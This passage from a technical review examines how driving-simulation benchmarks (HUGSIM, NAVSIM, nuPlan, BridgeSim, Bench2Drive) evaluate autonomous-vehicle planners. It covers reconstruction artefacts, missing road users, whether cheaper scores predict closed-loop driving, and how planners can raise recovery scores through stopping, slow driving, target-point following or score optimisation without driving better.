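Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that HUGSIM still renders poorly far from the recorded views and very close to objects. Bad reconstruction can also affect the score directly. HUGSIM detects collisions with buildings and fences by counting the blobs inside the ego vehicle's outline. It ignores faint blobs and allows a certain number of others, but enough stray blobs could still register as a crash.

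How far planners stray depends on the test's rules. *FlashDrive* (2026), a paper on speeding up a driving model, reports maximum distances of 20.0 and 22.4 m from the recorded path for two versions of the model on 100 AlpaSim clips. Some of that distance may come from cars driving past the end of the path, but a car 20 m to the side would be beyond most streets. The challenge's 4 m limit at least stops runs from earning points where the images are unlikely to be reliable. A tester could also have each planner drive from the same off-course positions in CARLA, once with clean images and once with typical reconstruction errors added, to measure how much of its failure rate the errors cause.

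### Road users that the recording car never saw

A reconstruction can contain only what the recording car's sensors detected. Suppose the car passed a parked lorry with a cyclist hidden behind it, and the cyclist turned into a side street before coming into view. The simulation would have no cyclist, so a planner that drifts left far enough to see behind the lorry would see only empty road or a blurred gap. It could then steer back through the space where the cyclist was and still get credit for a clean recovery.

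A pedestrian who came into view later causes a different problem. The recording shows her only from the moment she steps out, so she may appear suddenly in the simulation. A planner that arrives two seconds earlier than the human did, as Lao Siji often does, may pass before she appears. A planner that falls far behind can reach a junction after the recording car's sensors have lost sight of the traffic there.

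Missing road users mostly make planners look safer than they are, and the effect should be largest for planners that leave the recorded path. NeuroNCAP removes even the recorded traffic, except for the target vehicle, so a planner can swerve into the next lane without encountering other traffic. It also can't use pedestrians as targets because its renderer handles only rigid objects.

Testers can't reconstruct what the sensors missed, but they can mark the areas that no sensor observed and flag any run in which the car enters one. They could also place plausible road users in those areas, since HUGSIM and NeuroNCAP both allow inserted vehicles. CARLA doesn't have this problem because it creates every road user and records the position of each one, including those hidden behind a lorry.

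## Whether cheaper tests predict closed-loop driving

Closed-loop runs are slow, so developers prefer a faster test for everyday choices, such as which of two versions of a planner to keep. This works if the faster test has predictive validity, meaning that its scores predict how planners will do in closed-loop runs. Researchers measure this by running a set of planners through both tests and calculating how well the two sets of scores agree.

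Pearson's correlation, r, measures how close the planners lie to a straight line when their closed-loop scores are plotted against their scores on a substitute test. It is 1 if they all lie on a rising line, −1 if they all lie on a falling line, and 0 if there is no linear relationship. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, applies the same calculation to the planners' ranks, so only their order counts. R² is the share of the variation in closed-loop scores that a straight-line fit to the substitute scores accounts for. With a single substitute score, it equals r squared.

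Suppose four planners score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on the cheaper test and 50, 55, 60 and 90 in closed loop. Both tests rank the planners in the same order, so ρ is 1. The points don't lie on a straight line, so r is 0.90 and R² is 0.81. If you only want to pick the best planner, ρ matters most.

### Early comparisons

Codevilla and others found in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) that two networks with the same prediction error on recorded data could differ greatly in how well they drove. They also found that choosing more suitable validation data and a better error measure strengthened the correlation between offline error and driving performance.

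Later results also cast doubt on displacement errors as a predictor of closed-loop driving. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the best open-loop entry in the 2023 nuPlan competition did poorly in closed loop. It also cites a small network that matched the best open-loop results on nuScenes using only the car's own speed and acceleration.

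NAVSIM v1 (2024) compared several open-loop scores with nuPlan's closed-loop score (CLS). Displacement errors hardly correlated with CLS, while a score based on simulating the planned path agreed with it much better. The comparison did not show how much a second stage that starts off course would add.

### The 83-planner study

Cao and colleagues ran 83 planners through pseudo-simulation, which scores a plan from a recorded view and then plans from nearby off-course positions. They also ran them from the same 244 initial views in nuPlan's closed-loop simulator for 8 s, as long as the two stages together. The set had 37 rule-based and 46 learned planners. (The paper's text lists 40 rule-based ones, but 37 fits the total.)

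Scoring in two stages instead of one raised the correlation with the closed-loop score (CLS) from r = 0.83 to r = 0.89, and R² from about 0.7 to 0.8. Average displacement error and nuPlan's open-loop score had almost no correlation with the CLS.

If the scores follow a bell curve, these values mean that for two planners picked at random, the one with the higher two-stage score also has the higher CLS about 85% of the time. With the single-stage score, this falls to 81%.

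Pseudo-simulation is much less reliable at ordering planners whose scores are close. If pseudo-simulation scores and CLS both have a standard deviation of 20 points across planners, a planner with a 20-point lead in pseudo-simulation has the higher CLS about 92% of the time, but one with a 2-point lead only about 55% of the time. The three best planners on the March 2026 navhard leaderboard were within 3.4 points of each other, so their order is weak evidence of which would drive best in closed loop.

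Cao and colleagues also varied the design to see which choices mattered:

- **Weighting.** For the distance weights on the off-course starts, variances of 0.05 and 0.1 m² agreed best with the CLS. Wider weightings and plain averages did worse, and so did a mixture of nearest starts and distance weights.
- **Combining the stages.** Multiplying the two stage scores beat not only averaging them but also a compromise that multiplied the gates and averaged everything else.
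- **Number of views.** With only a quarter of the artificial views, about three per scene, r stayed above 0.85.

Testing a planner on one recorded view and three artificial views takes four planner calls, compared with the usual 13 and with 80 in closed loop. The resulting score still agrees with the CLS slightly better than a single-stage score does.

These settings were chosen using the same 83 planners on which the correlation was measured, so the reported 0.89 is probably a little too high. Choosing the settings on some types of planner and measuring the correlation on the others would test this.

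### Limits of the comparison

The 83 planners come from only five families: constant-motion baselines, planners based on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), variants of PDM-Closed, and versions of two learned planners, PlanCNN and UrbanDriver. If the planners were independent, the 95% confidence interval for r would be about 0.83 to 0.93. The real uncertainty is larger because versions of the same planner are likely to make similar mistakes.

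Very weak planners also make the correlation look better, because any sensible test will rank a planner that can't steer below PDM-Closed. In a subset of planners whose pseudo-simulation scores spread only a quarter as widely as those of the full set, r would fall from 0.89 to 0.44 if the error in predicting CLS stayed the same. Cao and colleagues say the agreement is particularly good among the learned planners, but a separate r for each family, or for the top 20 planners, would be more useful to someone choosing between strong planners.

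None of the 83 planners used camera images, so the rendered views did not affect the result. The study supports the choice and weighting of off-course positions. The evidence that the images are good enough comes from the separate rendering check on LTF.

Cao and colleagues also used a reduced version of EPDMS, leaving out traffic lights, lane keeping and extended comfort because nuPlan can't score them in closed loop. Lane keeping is the most direct sign of recovery in the navhard results, but this study provides no evidence on whether it predicts closed-loop driving.

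Finally, the simulator that produces the reference score uses IDM traffic and similar criteria to the test being evaluated. A planner suited to predictable traffic can do well in both, which raises the correlation without showing that the planner drives well anywhere else.

### Does the higher correlation come from measuring recovery?

One comparison gives some support for this. Cao and colleagues tried the single-stage test at both 4 s and 8 s, and the two-stage test beat both. Following the first plan for longer is therefore not enough, so the improvement must come from something in the second set of plans.

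However, the second stage does more than test planners off course. It also provides about 17 more views per scene, which reduces the noise in each planner's score, and covers a later stretch of road. A useful control would replace the off-course views with the same number of views along the human driver's path. If r still rose to 0.89, the displacement would not explain the increase.

A bigger problem is that the CLS measures recovery poorly. Two planners can have the same CLS even if one rarely drifts but can't recover when it does, while the other drifts often and always recovers. A perfect test of recovery would give them very different scores, which would lower its correlation with the CLS. In the control-noise tests by Canevaro and colleagues, for example, CaRL and PLUTO were one point apart without noise but almost 24 points apart under the strongest correlated noise. A test that perfectly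 predicted the noise-free CLS would not have shown this difference.

Cao and colleagues observe that pseudo-simulation usually gives lower scores than closed-loop simulation because the off-course starts expose failures that may never occur in a normal run. If those failures matter, some disagreement with the closed-loop score is desirable.

To check whether Stage 2 measures recovery, a tester could place each planner at the off-course starts in nuPlan, let it drive in closed loop for 10 s, and record whether it returns to its lane and stays there. The tester could then correlate the planners' recovery rates with their Stage 2 scores. Testing all 83 planners from 200 starts would take about 1.7 million planner calls, roughly as many as the study's original closed-loop runs required.

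### NAVSIM scores and Bench2Drive results

Wang and colleagues compared two benchmarks that differ far more, NAVSIM and the CARLA-based Bench2Drive. They collected published results for 15 planners rather than running any themselves. Eight of the 15 had both a PDMS from NAVSIM and a driving score from Bench2Drive.

| Planner | PDMS | Progress | Drivable area | No at-fault collision | Driving score |
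|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 91.9 | 97.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 96.0 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 96.8 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 97.7 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 97.4 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 98.6 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 89.2 |

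The rank correlation between PDMS and driving score was 0.90, and the two metrics ordered only 3 of the 28 pairs of planners differently. Among the subscores, progress predicted the driving score best (ρ = 0.83), followed by drivable area (0.71), time to collision (0.59) and at-fault collisions (0.45). Comfort was almost perfect for all eight planners, so it could not help separate them.

Wang and colleagues conclude that progress is the strongest single predictor, but this result is fragile because it rests on only eight planners. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.97 for progress and from below zero to almost 0.9 for collisions. Removing SafeDrive raises drivable area to 0.93, above progress at 0.89, so the ranking of these two predictors depends on a single planner.

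SafeDrive's result is also the hardest to explain. It scores highest on collision avoidance, drivable area and time to collision, but ranks only fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues say it drove cautiously and was penalized for being too slow. But by their own account, the Bench2Drive rules used for these figures measure slow driving separately and don't count it in the driving score. SafeDrive also has the third-highest progress score of the eight planners. Something other than slow driving probably lowered its rank, but the cause can't be determined from the published scores.

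The product of three subscores (collisions, drivable area and progress) also gives ρ = 0.90, and so does the sum of drivable area and progress. The product may be a simpler substitute for PDMS, as Wang and colleagues present it, but with so few planners, many different formulas will produce the same ranking. The ranking is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues put the variation between repeated Bench2Drive runs at about 5 points, and some adjacent planners in the table differ by less than that.

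Across seven planners, the paper reports a correlation of ρ = −0.36 between distance from the human path and closed-loop driving performance, but recalculating it from the published numbers gives −0.14. With only seven planners, both values are too close to zero to suggest that a smaller distance means better driving.

The comparison is also normally between planner designs rather than individual trained networks, because developers train one version of a planner on real images for NAVSIM and another on CARLA images for Bench2Drive. A high correlation then means that a design that works well on one benchmark tends to work well on the other. It does not establish that a particular trained network's score predicts how that network will drive. Wang and colleagues cite a Waymo report that found nearly the opposite pattern for its own measures. Within one family of networks, open-loop error and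 closed-loop failures fell together as the networks and datasets grew, but the relationship did not hold across different designs.

For recovery, the main limitation is that PDMS uses only recorded views. Five of the 15 planners also have an EPDMS. All five scores are above 85, while the best two-stage scores are below 57, so the five must come from the single-stage test. Their rank correlation with the driving scores is 0.40, which means very little for five planners. The study contains no two-stage scores, so it can't show whether adding off-course views would improve the prediction.

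### Longer runs in BridgeSim

A four-second score might fail to predict a longer drive even if it predicts the next four seconds well. *BridgeSim* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with planners trained on NAVSIM. Its simulator rebuilds recorded scenes in a game-style engine and draws new camera images as the car moves. The driving score is route completion multiplied by the run's average EPDMS, which is calculated without its progress term.

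One study scored each planner's four-second plans on scenes from navhard, then let the planner drive in closed loop for 4, 8, 12 and 16 s. The two scores agreed fairly well when the drive lasted four seconds, as long as the plan, but the correlation fell quickly for longer drives. This is to be expected, because after four seconds the car depends entirely on plans that start from states the planner itself produced. Pseudo-simulation extends the test to 8 s by adding one more set of plans, but Cao and colleagues did not compare it with longer drives.

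The size of the decline is very uncertain because the correlations come from only four or five planners. With five, r must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically distinguishable from zero. A single planner that gets stuck at 12 s could also change the curve a lot.

Zhao and colleagues then tried to separate two reasons for the disagreement. The first is visual shift: a planner trained on photographs may misread images from a game engine. When they kept the car on the recorded path and changed only the images, the planned paths deviated much more from the human's. They then trained a network to convert the planner's internal features for the new images into features like those it produces for photographs. This removed most of the effect, so they regard visual shift as largely repairable.

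The second reason is objective mismatch. Planners learn to produce a good complete path, but in closed loop the car follows only the start of each path before the planner makes another. To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues took planners that generate several candidate paths and chose among the paths using either the planner's own learned scoring or each path's true EPDMS. Choosing by the true score led to better driving, and its advantage widened as the drives grew longer than the four-second plans. They conclude that objective mismatch is the main cause of the gap.

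The experiment shows that planners often generate a better path than the one they choose, but it is weaker evidence about why. The true EPDMS uses exact positions and maps, so part of its advantage comes from perfect perception rather than a better objective. It is also the main component of the score that Zhao and colleagues use to judge the drive.

Four of the camera-based planners they tested also appear on the navhard leaderboard, so their published results allow a further check. RAP was trained partly on simplified drawings of scenes, and LTFv6 is a newer version of LTF.

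| Planner | Two-stage EPDMS on navhard | BridgeSim driving score, 8 s |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 54.5 | 42.8 |
| RAP | 39.6 | 52.1 |
| LTFv6 | 31.9 | 26.3 |
| LTF | 25.1 | 50.1 |

The rank correlation is exactly zero. LTF scores less than half as much as DrivoR on navhard but beats it in BridgeSim, on scenes from the same set. Four planners are far too few for a firm conclusion, and none of them had its features corrected for the new images. Visual shift could therefore explain much of the reordering, since DrivoR may cope worse with game-style graphics. Still, given this result, we can't assume that the correlation of 0.89 among planners without cameras holds for planners with them. Repeating the comparison with more planners and the image correction switched on would be a much better test.

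### Evidence from real vehicles

None of these comparisons includes results from a real car, and Cao and colleagues explicitly make no claim about real vehicles. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) partly address this gap in *Beyond the Benchmark*. They recorded 51 minutes of human driving over 13.2 km of city streets with their own car, then adapted a released planner called SimWAM to it.

The open-loop score is an EPDMS with extra rules for stop signs, crosswalks and people directing traffic. The closed-loop tests used a generative world model, a network that produces new front-camera video as the planner steers. The planner drove through 90 4-second events, replanning about every half second. In half of the events, the original planner had failed on the recorded frames.

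| Version of the planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| Imitation on the new recordings | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Then reinforcement learning on the open-loop score | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning in the world model | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% |
| Then reinforcement learning with the car's state updated | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

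The version with the best open-loop score has the lowest success rate. It trails the released planner by 4 points, or about four events, which could be chance, but its 17-point gap to the most successful version is too large to reasonably attribute to chance. Zhu and colleagues had trained the trailing version to raise its open-loop score, a practice the next section examines.

Zhu and colleagues traced the failure to speed. After the planner was trained on the open-loop score, the first segment of its plans was on average 0.70 m/s faster than the car was going. This kind of error hardly affects the score, which changed by less than 0.001 when they made the start of recorded human paths 1 m/s faster. In closed loop, each plan starts from the higher speed that the previous one produced, so the error could add up to about 5 m/s over seven or eight plans if nothing corrected it.

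The same training steps gave a different result on NAVSIM scenes, where the version trained on the open-loop score succeeded in 89.6% of events, compared with 53.9% for the released planner and 90.9% for the best version. The open-loop score identified the large improvement over the released planner but not the best of the good versions. How well it predicts closed-loop driving therefore depends on the scenes as well as the planners.

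Zhu and colleagues also tried a test between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The planner receives the recorded images, but its speed and other state inputs follow from its own earlier plans. In two comparisons between planner versions, they looked at the events where only one version succeeded in closed loop. Ordinary open-loop scores were higher for the successful version in 43% and 49% of these events, no better than chance, while scores from the intermediate test were higher for it in 73% and 69%. A run of the intermediate test takes 0.9 s, compared with 17 s in the world model. The test can quickly find speed errors that build up, but it can't measure recovery from a sideways offset, because the images still come from the human driver's position.

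These results are closer to real driving than the others because the scenes were recorded by a real car's cameras on real streets. The closed loop is still a simulation, in which other road users replay their recorded movements. When Zhu and colleagues checked it, the human's recorded path completed all 90 events, and simulated images led to nearly the same plans as real ones, with endpoints a median of 0.15 m apart. Both checks are reassuring for a four-second drive near the recorded path, but they don't show how the world model behaves when the car is a metre or two off course.

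The closest real-vehicle evidence on recovery comes from a 1:10-scale car tested by Ilie and colleagues. The controller that did best in their simulation also did far better than the simplest one on the car. Their controllers didn't use cameras, so this result doesn't show whether a camera-based planner's score on off-course views predicts how well it drives on a real street.

A closed test track could provide that evidence. A safety driver would bring the car to a set offset, hand over to the planner, and take back control if it failed to return. Running the same starts in simulation would show how well simulated and real results agree. Good agreement would also reduce the track time needed. If the two sets of results have correlation c across starts, a tester with plenty of simulated runs can use them to correct the track average for an unusually easy or hard selection of starts. This multiplies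 the variance of the estimate by 1 − c². With c = 0.7, about half as many track runs would give the same precision.

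## How a recovery score can reward the wrong behaviour

A planner can raise its score on tests that start it off course without getting better at returning to its lane. Some ways of doing this follow from the scoring formulas, and others have appeared in tests of real planners.

| Behaviour | Evidence that it can raise the score |
|---|---|
| Stopping off course | Calculation from the formula |
| Driving slowly | Calculation, and a leaderboard pattern with other possible causes |
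| Steering towards route points that the test supplies | Demonstrated in CARLA |
| Improving what the score counts while other behaviour gets worse | Demonstrated with released planners |
| Getting used to the test's artificial images | Plausible but unproven |

### Stopping

As shown earlier, a stationary car away from the lane centre can score 9/16, or 0.56, under EPDMS. If it is close enough to the centre to pass lane keeping, it scores 11/16, or 0.69.

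Suppose another planner always tries to return. It scores 0.95 when it succeeds and 0 when it hits another car or leaves the road. If it fails a share f of the time, its average score is 0.95 × (1 − f), which drops below 0.5625 once f exceeds 1 − 0.5625/0.95, or about 41%. It scores lower than a stationary car that passes lane keeping once it fails more than 28% of the time.

Failure rates like these are realistic. On navhard's off-course views, LTFv6 averages 79.8 for avoiding at-fault collisions and 75.5 for staying on the drivable area. If its failures on the four gates were independent, it would pass all four on about half the starts.

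A moving car that brakes still makes some progress before it stops. Within nuPlan's comfort limits of about 4 m/s² for braking and 4 m/s³ for jerk, a car at 10 m/s needs about 3.5 s and 17 m to stop. If PDM-Closed could have covered 40 m, the car gets 0.43 for progress. It probably loses the points for extended comfort, because a plan made half a second earlier would have started braking earlier. If it also fails lane keeping, it scores 0.57, almost the same as the stationary car.

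A planner that braked at every start could therefore get about 0.69 in Stage 1 and 0.56 in Stage 2, for a product of 0.39. LTFv6 scores 0.32 on navhard. The 0.39 is an upper estimate, since a braking car can still leave the road on a bend or stop too close to something. The March 2026 leaderboard includes a constant-velocity baseline but no braking one. Adding one would take very little work and show how much of each planner's score it could get just by stopping.

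### How the benchmarks measure progress

A stationary car can get full marks for progress in NAVSIM v1. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule. For both the tested plan and PDM-Closed's, the evaluator multiplies the distance covered by the plan's gate scores. If the larger result is over 5 m, the tested plan's progress score is its own result divided by the larger one. Otherwise, the tested plan gets full marks for progress unless it scores 0 on a gate.

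The rule works well in a queue, where a car loses no points for staying put. But it also gives a stopped car full marks when PDM-Closed's path fails a gate completely, because the reference distance then becomes zero. Stopping may be right there, or a better planner might have found a way through.

NAVSIM v2 must have changed at least part of this rule. If failed plans still scored zero for progress, a planner's average progress couldn't exceed its average for staying on the drivable area. But in Cao and colleagues' leaderboard, the constant-velocity planner averages 77.5 for progress on the recorded views and only 42.8 for the drivable area. If version 2 kept the 5 m threshold, a stationary car 1 m off centre would score 14/16, or 0.88, in scenes where PDM-Closed could not safely travel more than 5 m. It would score 0.56 only in the other scenes.

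nuPlan's making-progress gate gives 0 to a car that covers less than a fifth of the human's distance. This catches the braking car in a 15-second scene, because 17 m is only 11% of the 150 m that a human would cover at 10 m/s. In a four-second test it wouldn't, because 17 m is 43% of 40 m. If the reference keeps a constant speed, a 20% gate in a four-second test catches only cars that start below about 2.6 m/s. Continuing the simulation for longer would therefore do more to expose stopping than adding nuPlan's gate to EPDMS.

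Sometimes stopping is the right way to begin a recovery. Suppose the ego vehicle has drifted halfway into the lane on its left, and a bus now occupies the space on its right. The ego vehicle can brake, let the bus pass and return behind it, but this may take longer than four seconds. A planner that waits for the bus and one that never moves again get the same score. To distinguish them, the tester would need to continue the run after the bus has gone and record whether the car starts moving again.

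### Caution

ZTRS learned to choose among possible paths by their scores, without imitating human driving. It makes much less progress than LTFv6 on navhard but scores 16 points higher.

| Criterion | ZTRS, Stage 1 → Stage 2 | LTFv6, Stage 1 → Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 66.6 → 63.5 | 84.4 → 89.5 |
| No at-fault collision | 98.8 → 91.1 | 96.5 → 79.8 |
| Drivable area | 97.5 → 90.4 | 86.6 → 75.5 |
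| Driving direction | 100.0 → 95.7 | 99.2 → 86.2 |
| Time to collision | 98.8 → 89.7 | 95.1 → 76.0 |
| Lane keeping | 96.2 → 60.4 | 94.4 → 50.0 |
| EPDMS, both stages | 48.1 | 31.9 |

ZTRS leads because of the gates. Multiplying the average values of the four gates in Stage 2 gives 0.78 for ZTRS and 0.51 for LTFv6, while the weighted averages of the remaining criteria are nearly equal, at 0.76 and 0.78. ZTRS loses about 8 points in the weighted average because of its lower progress, but makes up most of this on time to collision.

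The formula can reward a planner for giving up progress to improve its gate result. If a planner with a weighted average of 0.90 gives up 26 points of progress, its average drops to 0.82. Its overall score still rises if driving more slowly raises its gate result by a tenth, for example from 0.80 to 0.88. Slowing down may be a good choice for a car returning to its lane beside traffic.

The comparison shows that a planner can make little progress and still score well. The two planners differ in many other ways, so it doesn't establish that slow driving caused the higher score. ZTRS probably does recover better, because it also passes lane keeping more often on the off-course views, where the constant-velocity planner passes 47.9% of the time. To isolate the effect of speed, a tester could slow LTFv6 by a quarter along the same planned paths and score it again.

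Low progress isn't necessary for a high score either. *SimScale* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) added simulated driving to the training of a planner called GTRS-Dense. In the smaller of the planner's two versions, Stage 2 progress rose from 55.9 to 80.2 and the total score from 38.3 to 46.9.

### Borrowed recovery

Planners in CARLA often receive target points, which are positions along the intended route. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023), Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger found that leading CARLA planners recover from sideways errors because they tend strongly to steer towards these points. According to KE:SAI's summary of this research, such planners steer towards a target point even when it lies off the road.

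If a car is 1 m off centre and the next target point is on the centre line 40 m ahead, a planner that takes the shortcut of heading straight for that point needs to turn only 1.4 degrees. At 10 m/s, the car halves its offset in 2 s without the planner using the camera image. A recovery test that supplies accurate target points would count this as a success.

Real cars have navigation systems too, so it is reasonable for a planner to use a route. But a simulator can place the route points exactly on the lane centre, while a real car's map and position estimate contain errors. If these errors shift the route 2 m to the right, a planner that follows the points will steer a correctly placed car over the lane line. Kieto's planner receives lane-centre points computed from the simulator's map and may have recovered by following them.

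A tester can measure this dependence by running the planner three times from each off-course start, once with correct points, once with no points and once with points shifted 1 m sideways. A planner that finds the lane by camera should end up in nearly the same place each time, while one that follows the points will settle about 1 m to the side in the third run. Planners can't use this shortcut in pseudo-simulation, where they receive only a command to go left, straight or right.

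KE:SAI's training recipe of November 2026 is meant to prevent the habit from forming. The network first learns to interpret the scene and then learns to drive without target points. It receives the points only in the last stage, when the part that processes images no longer changes. Even then, the software removes each of the three points with a probability of 91%, so about 75% of the examples (0.91³) contain none. KE:SAI found that, for the same amount of computation, adding the points late worked better than supplying them from the start.

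At a fork, a planner without target points has no information about which way the human went, so a network trained to minimise its average error may plan a path between the two roads. KE:SAI uses a diffusion model, which can learn both paths and output one.

### Training on the score

When developers train a planner to raise its benchmark score, the score becomes less reliable as evidence of good driving. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure tends to lose its value once people make it a target. Developers train planners on these scores mainly through score distillation and reinforcement learning.

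In score distillation, a network learns to predict how the benchmark would score a path. The benchmark's evaluator uses maps and the future positions of other cars, which a planner doesn't have on the road, so the network must estimate the score from camera images. The planner in *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates 64 paths, predicts the subscores of each, combines them with the PDMS formula and drives the path with the highest total.

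Choosing the path with the highest predicted score also favours paths whose scores are overestimated. Suppose all 64 paths deserve a score of 0.80 and the predictions have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The chosen path will have a predicted score of about 0.92, though it is no better than the others. If the network overrates a certain kind of bad path, the planner will keep choosing it.

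Ang and colleagues warn that directly maximising a learned score can exploit the score's errors or make the generated paths too similar, so they train the path generator towards several high-scoring paths at once and discourage large changes. Their planner reaches 94.5 PDMS and 48.3 on navhard.

In reinforcement learning, the planner proposes several plans for a scene, the evaluator scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose four plans score 0.9, 0.9, 0.6 and 0. If training compares each score with the group's average of 0.6, both plans that scored 0.9 become more likely by the same amount, even if one of them uses the oncoming lane. PDMS gives driving direction no weight, so training on PDMS doesn't penalize that plan for driving in the wrong direction.

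### Planners before and after optimization

Zhu and colleagues compared planners before and after developers had optimized them for a score, using released networks and training none themselves. ReCogDrive (in two sizes), Qwen-Drive and NoRD each have one version trained by imitation and another trained further with reinforcement learning. DiffusionDrive's second version also adds reinforcement learning, and GTRS-Dense replaces expert supervision with score distillation. TOAD leaves a trained planner unchanged and searches for higher-scoring paths while driving.

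The table gives results on navtest, which uses only recorded views. EPDMS comes from rescoring the same plans with the newer formula. Heading jitter measures how much the planned path wobbles from one half-second segment to the next.

| Planner | PDMS | Change in EPDMS | Change in lane keeping | Heading jitter (radians) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 86.3 → 90.5 | +1.9 | −5.8 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
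| ReCogDrive, large | 86.9 → 90.3 | +1.7 | −2.5 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| Qwen-Drive | 87.9 → 90.5 | +1.9 | −1.2 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
| DiffusionDrive | 88.1 → 90.9 | +0.3 | −2.0 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 73.8 → 84.6 | +9.7 | +1.4 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
| GTRS-Dense | 89.3 → 90.3 | +0.3 | −0.9 | 0.48 → 0.50 |
| TOAD | 94.8 → 94.9 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.39 → 0.25 |

PDMS rose in every pair, although TOAD's gain is within the statistical uncertainty. Lane keeping, which PDMS leaves out, fell in every pair except NoRD, so optimizing a score doesn't always make the omitted behaviour worse. NoRD started from a much lower score and had more room to improve at everything.

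NoRD's progress figure rose by 9 points even though the planner's paths became slower and shorter. The rise came from fewer plans failing a gate completely, which PDMS scores as zero progress. The share of plans that avoided this rose from 82% to 92%, while their average progress stayed at 0.85.

Zhu and colleagues identify three blind spots that could explain such results: missing criteria, the effect of the controller, and pass marks that hide differences in comfort. They tested the first two by changing plans directly. For the third, they left the plans unchanged, measured the motion and rescored it with continuous comfort scores.

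- **Missing criteria.** They built 42 pairs of plans with the same speed profile, one following the route and the other shifted sideways into the wrong direction of travel. The wrong-way plans covered an average of 8.8 m against traffic, yet PDMS differed by only 0.00002. With driving direction as a gate, the difference would have been 0.80.
- **Pass marks.** Comfort failed in only 0.14% of the cases they examined, so it hardly affected the scores. In 274 of 450 scenes, several of DiffusionDrive's 800 candidate paths tied for the best PDMS, and the tied paths ranged from nearly smooth to very wobbly.
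- **The tracking controller.** NAVSIM's controller smooths out much of the wobble before the evaluator scores the motion. Removing about 70% of the jitter from DiffusionDrive's plans changed PDMS by less than 0.01.

Unlike PDMS, EPDMS checks driving direction, at least outside intersections. TOAD's results suggest that this helps. When its search used PDMS, the path with the best predicted score followed the driving direction less often after a single round of search. When the objective included direction, compliance rose slightly on both the recorded and off-course views. The two versions of TOAD also differ in other ways, so the improvement may not be due to the added criterion alone.

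The blind spots don't always cause serious harm. In nuPlan, reinforcement learning raised the Plan-R1 planner's average peak jerk from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³. The comfort check couldn't detect this increase, but both values are far below the limit of 4.13 m/s³. After the training, the planner also left the road less often.

### Gains that disappear off course

Zhu and colleagues ran four of the pairs through both stages of navhard, where the planners had to replan from the off-course views.

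| Planner | Drivable area, Stage 1 | Drivable area, Stage 2 | Extended comfort, Stage 2 | EPDMS, both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | +8.0 | +0.5 | −37.8 | 27.8 → 27.0 |
| ReCogDrive, large | +6.9 | +0.8 | −52.7 | 26.3 → 25.5 |
| Qwen-Drive | +5.3 | +2.9 | −29.6 | 30.3 → 30.6 |
| NoRD | +18.4 | +12.0 | +3.8 | 17.8 → 25.7 |

After reinforcement learning, ReCogDrive stays on the road much more often in Stage 1, which uses recorded views, but hardly more often in Stage 2, which starts it off course. Lane keeping in Stage 2 also improves by less than one point for both sizes of ReCogDrive and for Qwen-Drive. For these planners, learning to score well on recorded views improved their recovery very little.

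The total scores make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Rescoring the planners' existing plans on the same 450 initial views had raised ReCogDrive's and Qwen-Drive's scores by 6 to 8 points, but these gains disappeared when the two made new plans in Stage 1. Zhu and colleagues attribute the loss to using rendered images instead of recorded ones. But extended comfort also fell by 44 to 56 points in Stage 1, enough to lower the weighted average by 5 to 7 points. If the rescoring left out extended comfort, as its list of criteria suggests, this fall explains most of the loss. Lower extended comfort means that successive plans disagree more, which doesn't necessarily make any one of them unsafe.

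### Gains that depend on the controller

In a closed-loop test, Zhu and colleagues kept the planners, scenes and scoring the same but changed how the car carried out the plans. The test used 288 difficult scenes, each lasting four seconds, with a new plan every half second. In one setting, the usual controller steered a simulated car along the plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the car to the exact position the plan gave for half a second ahead.

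| Planner | PDMS with the controller | PDMS with playback |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, small | 58.0 → 79.8 | 68.8 → 45.2 |
| ReCogDrive, large | 62.8 → 78.6 | 69.0 → 49.0 |
| Qwen-Drive | 69.7 → 83.4 | 78.7 → 39.8 |
| NoRD | 46.2 → 64.8 | 51.6 → 67.2 |
| TOAD | 84.3 → 91.6 | 76.1 → 85.4 |

Reinforcement learning made ReCogDrive and Qwen-Drive better with the controller but much worse with playback. It reduced the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27 with the controller, but increased it from 26 to 111 with playback.

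Qwen-Drive's speed shows how this can happen. With playback, 83% of the plans from its optimized version slowed the car between half a second and one second ahead. But each new plan started faster than the previous plan had specified, by an average of about 2.2 m/s. In one scene, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road. With the controller, the average increase between plans was only 0.6 m/s. *Beyond the Benchmark*, by the same lead authors, found a similar speed error in a planner trained on an open-loop score.

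The reversal comes from repeated planning. When Zhu and colleagues kept Qwen-Drive's first plan for the whole four seconds, switching to playback changed the optimized version's score by only half a point.

A real car has inertia and a controller, so playback isn't the more realistic setting, and a planner that works well with a controller may be perfectly good. The result is still a warning for recovery tests, because a planner can come to rely on its controller to compensate for bad requests. Such a planner might recover in one simulator but fail in another, or in a car that follows plans more closely.

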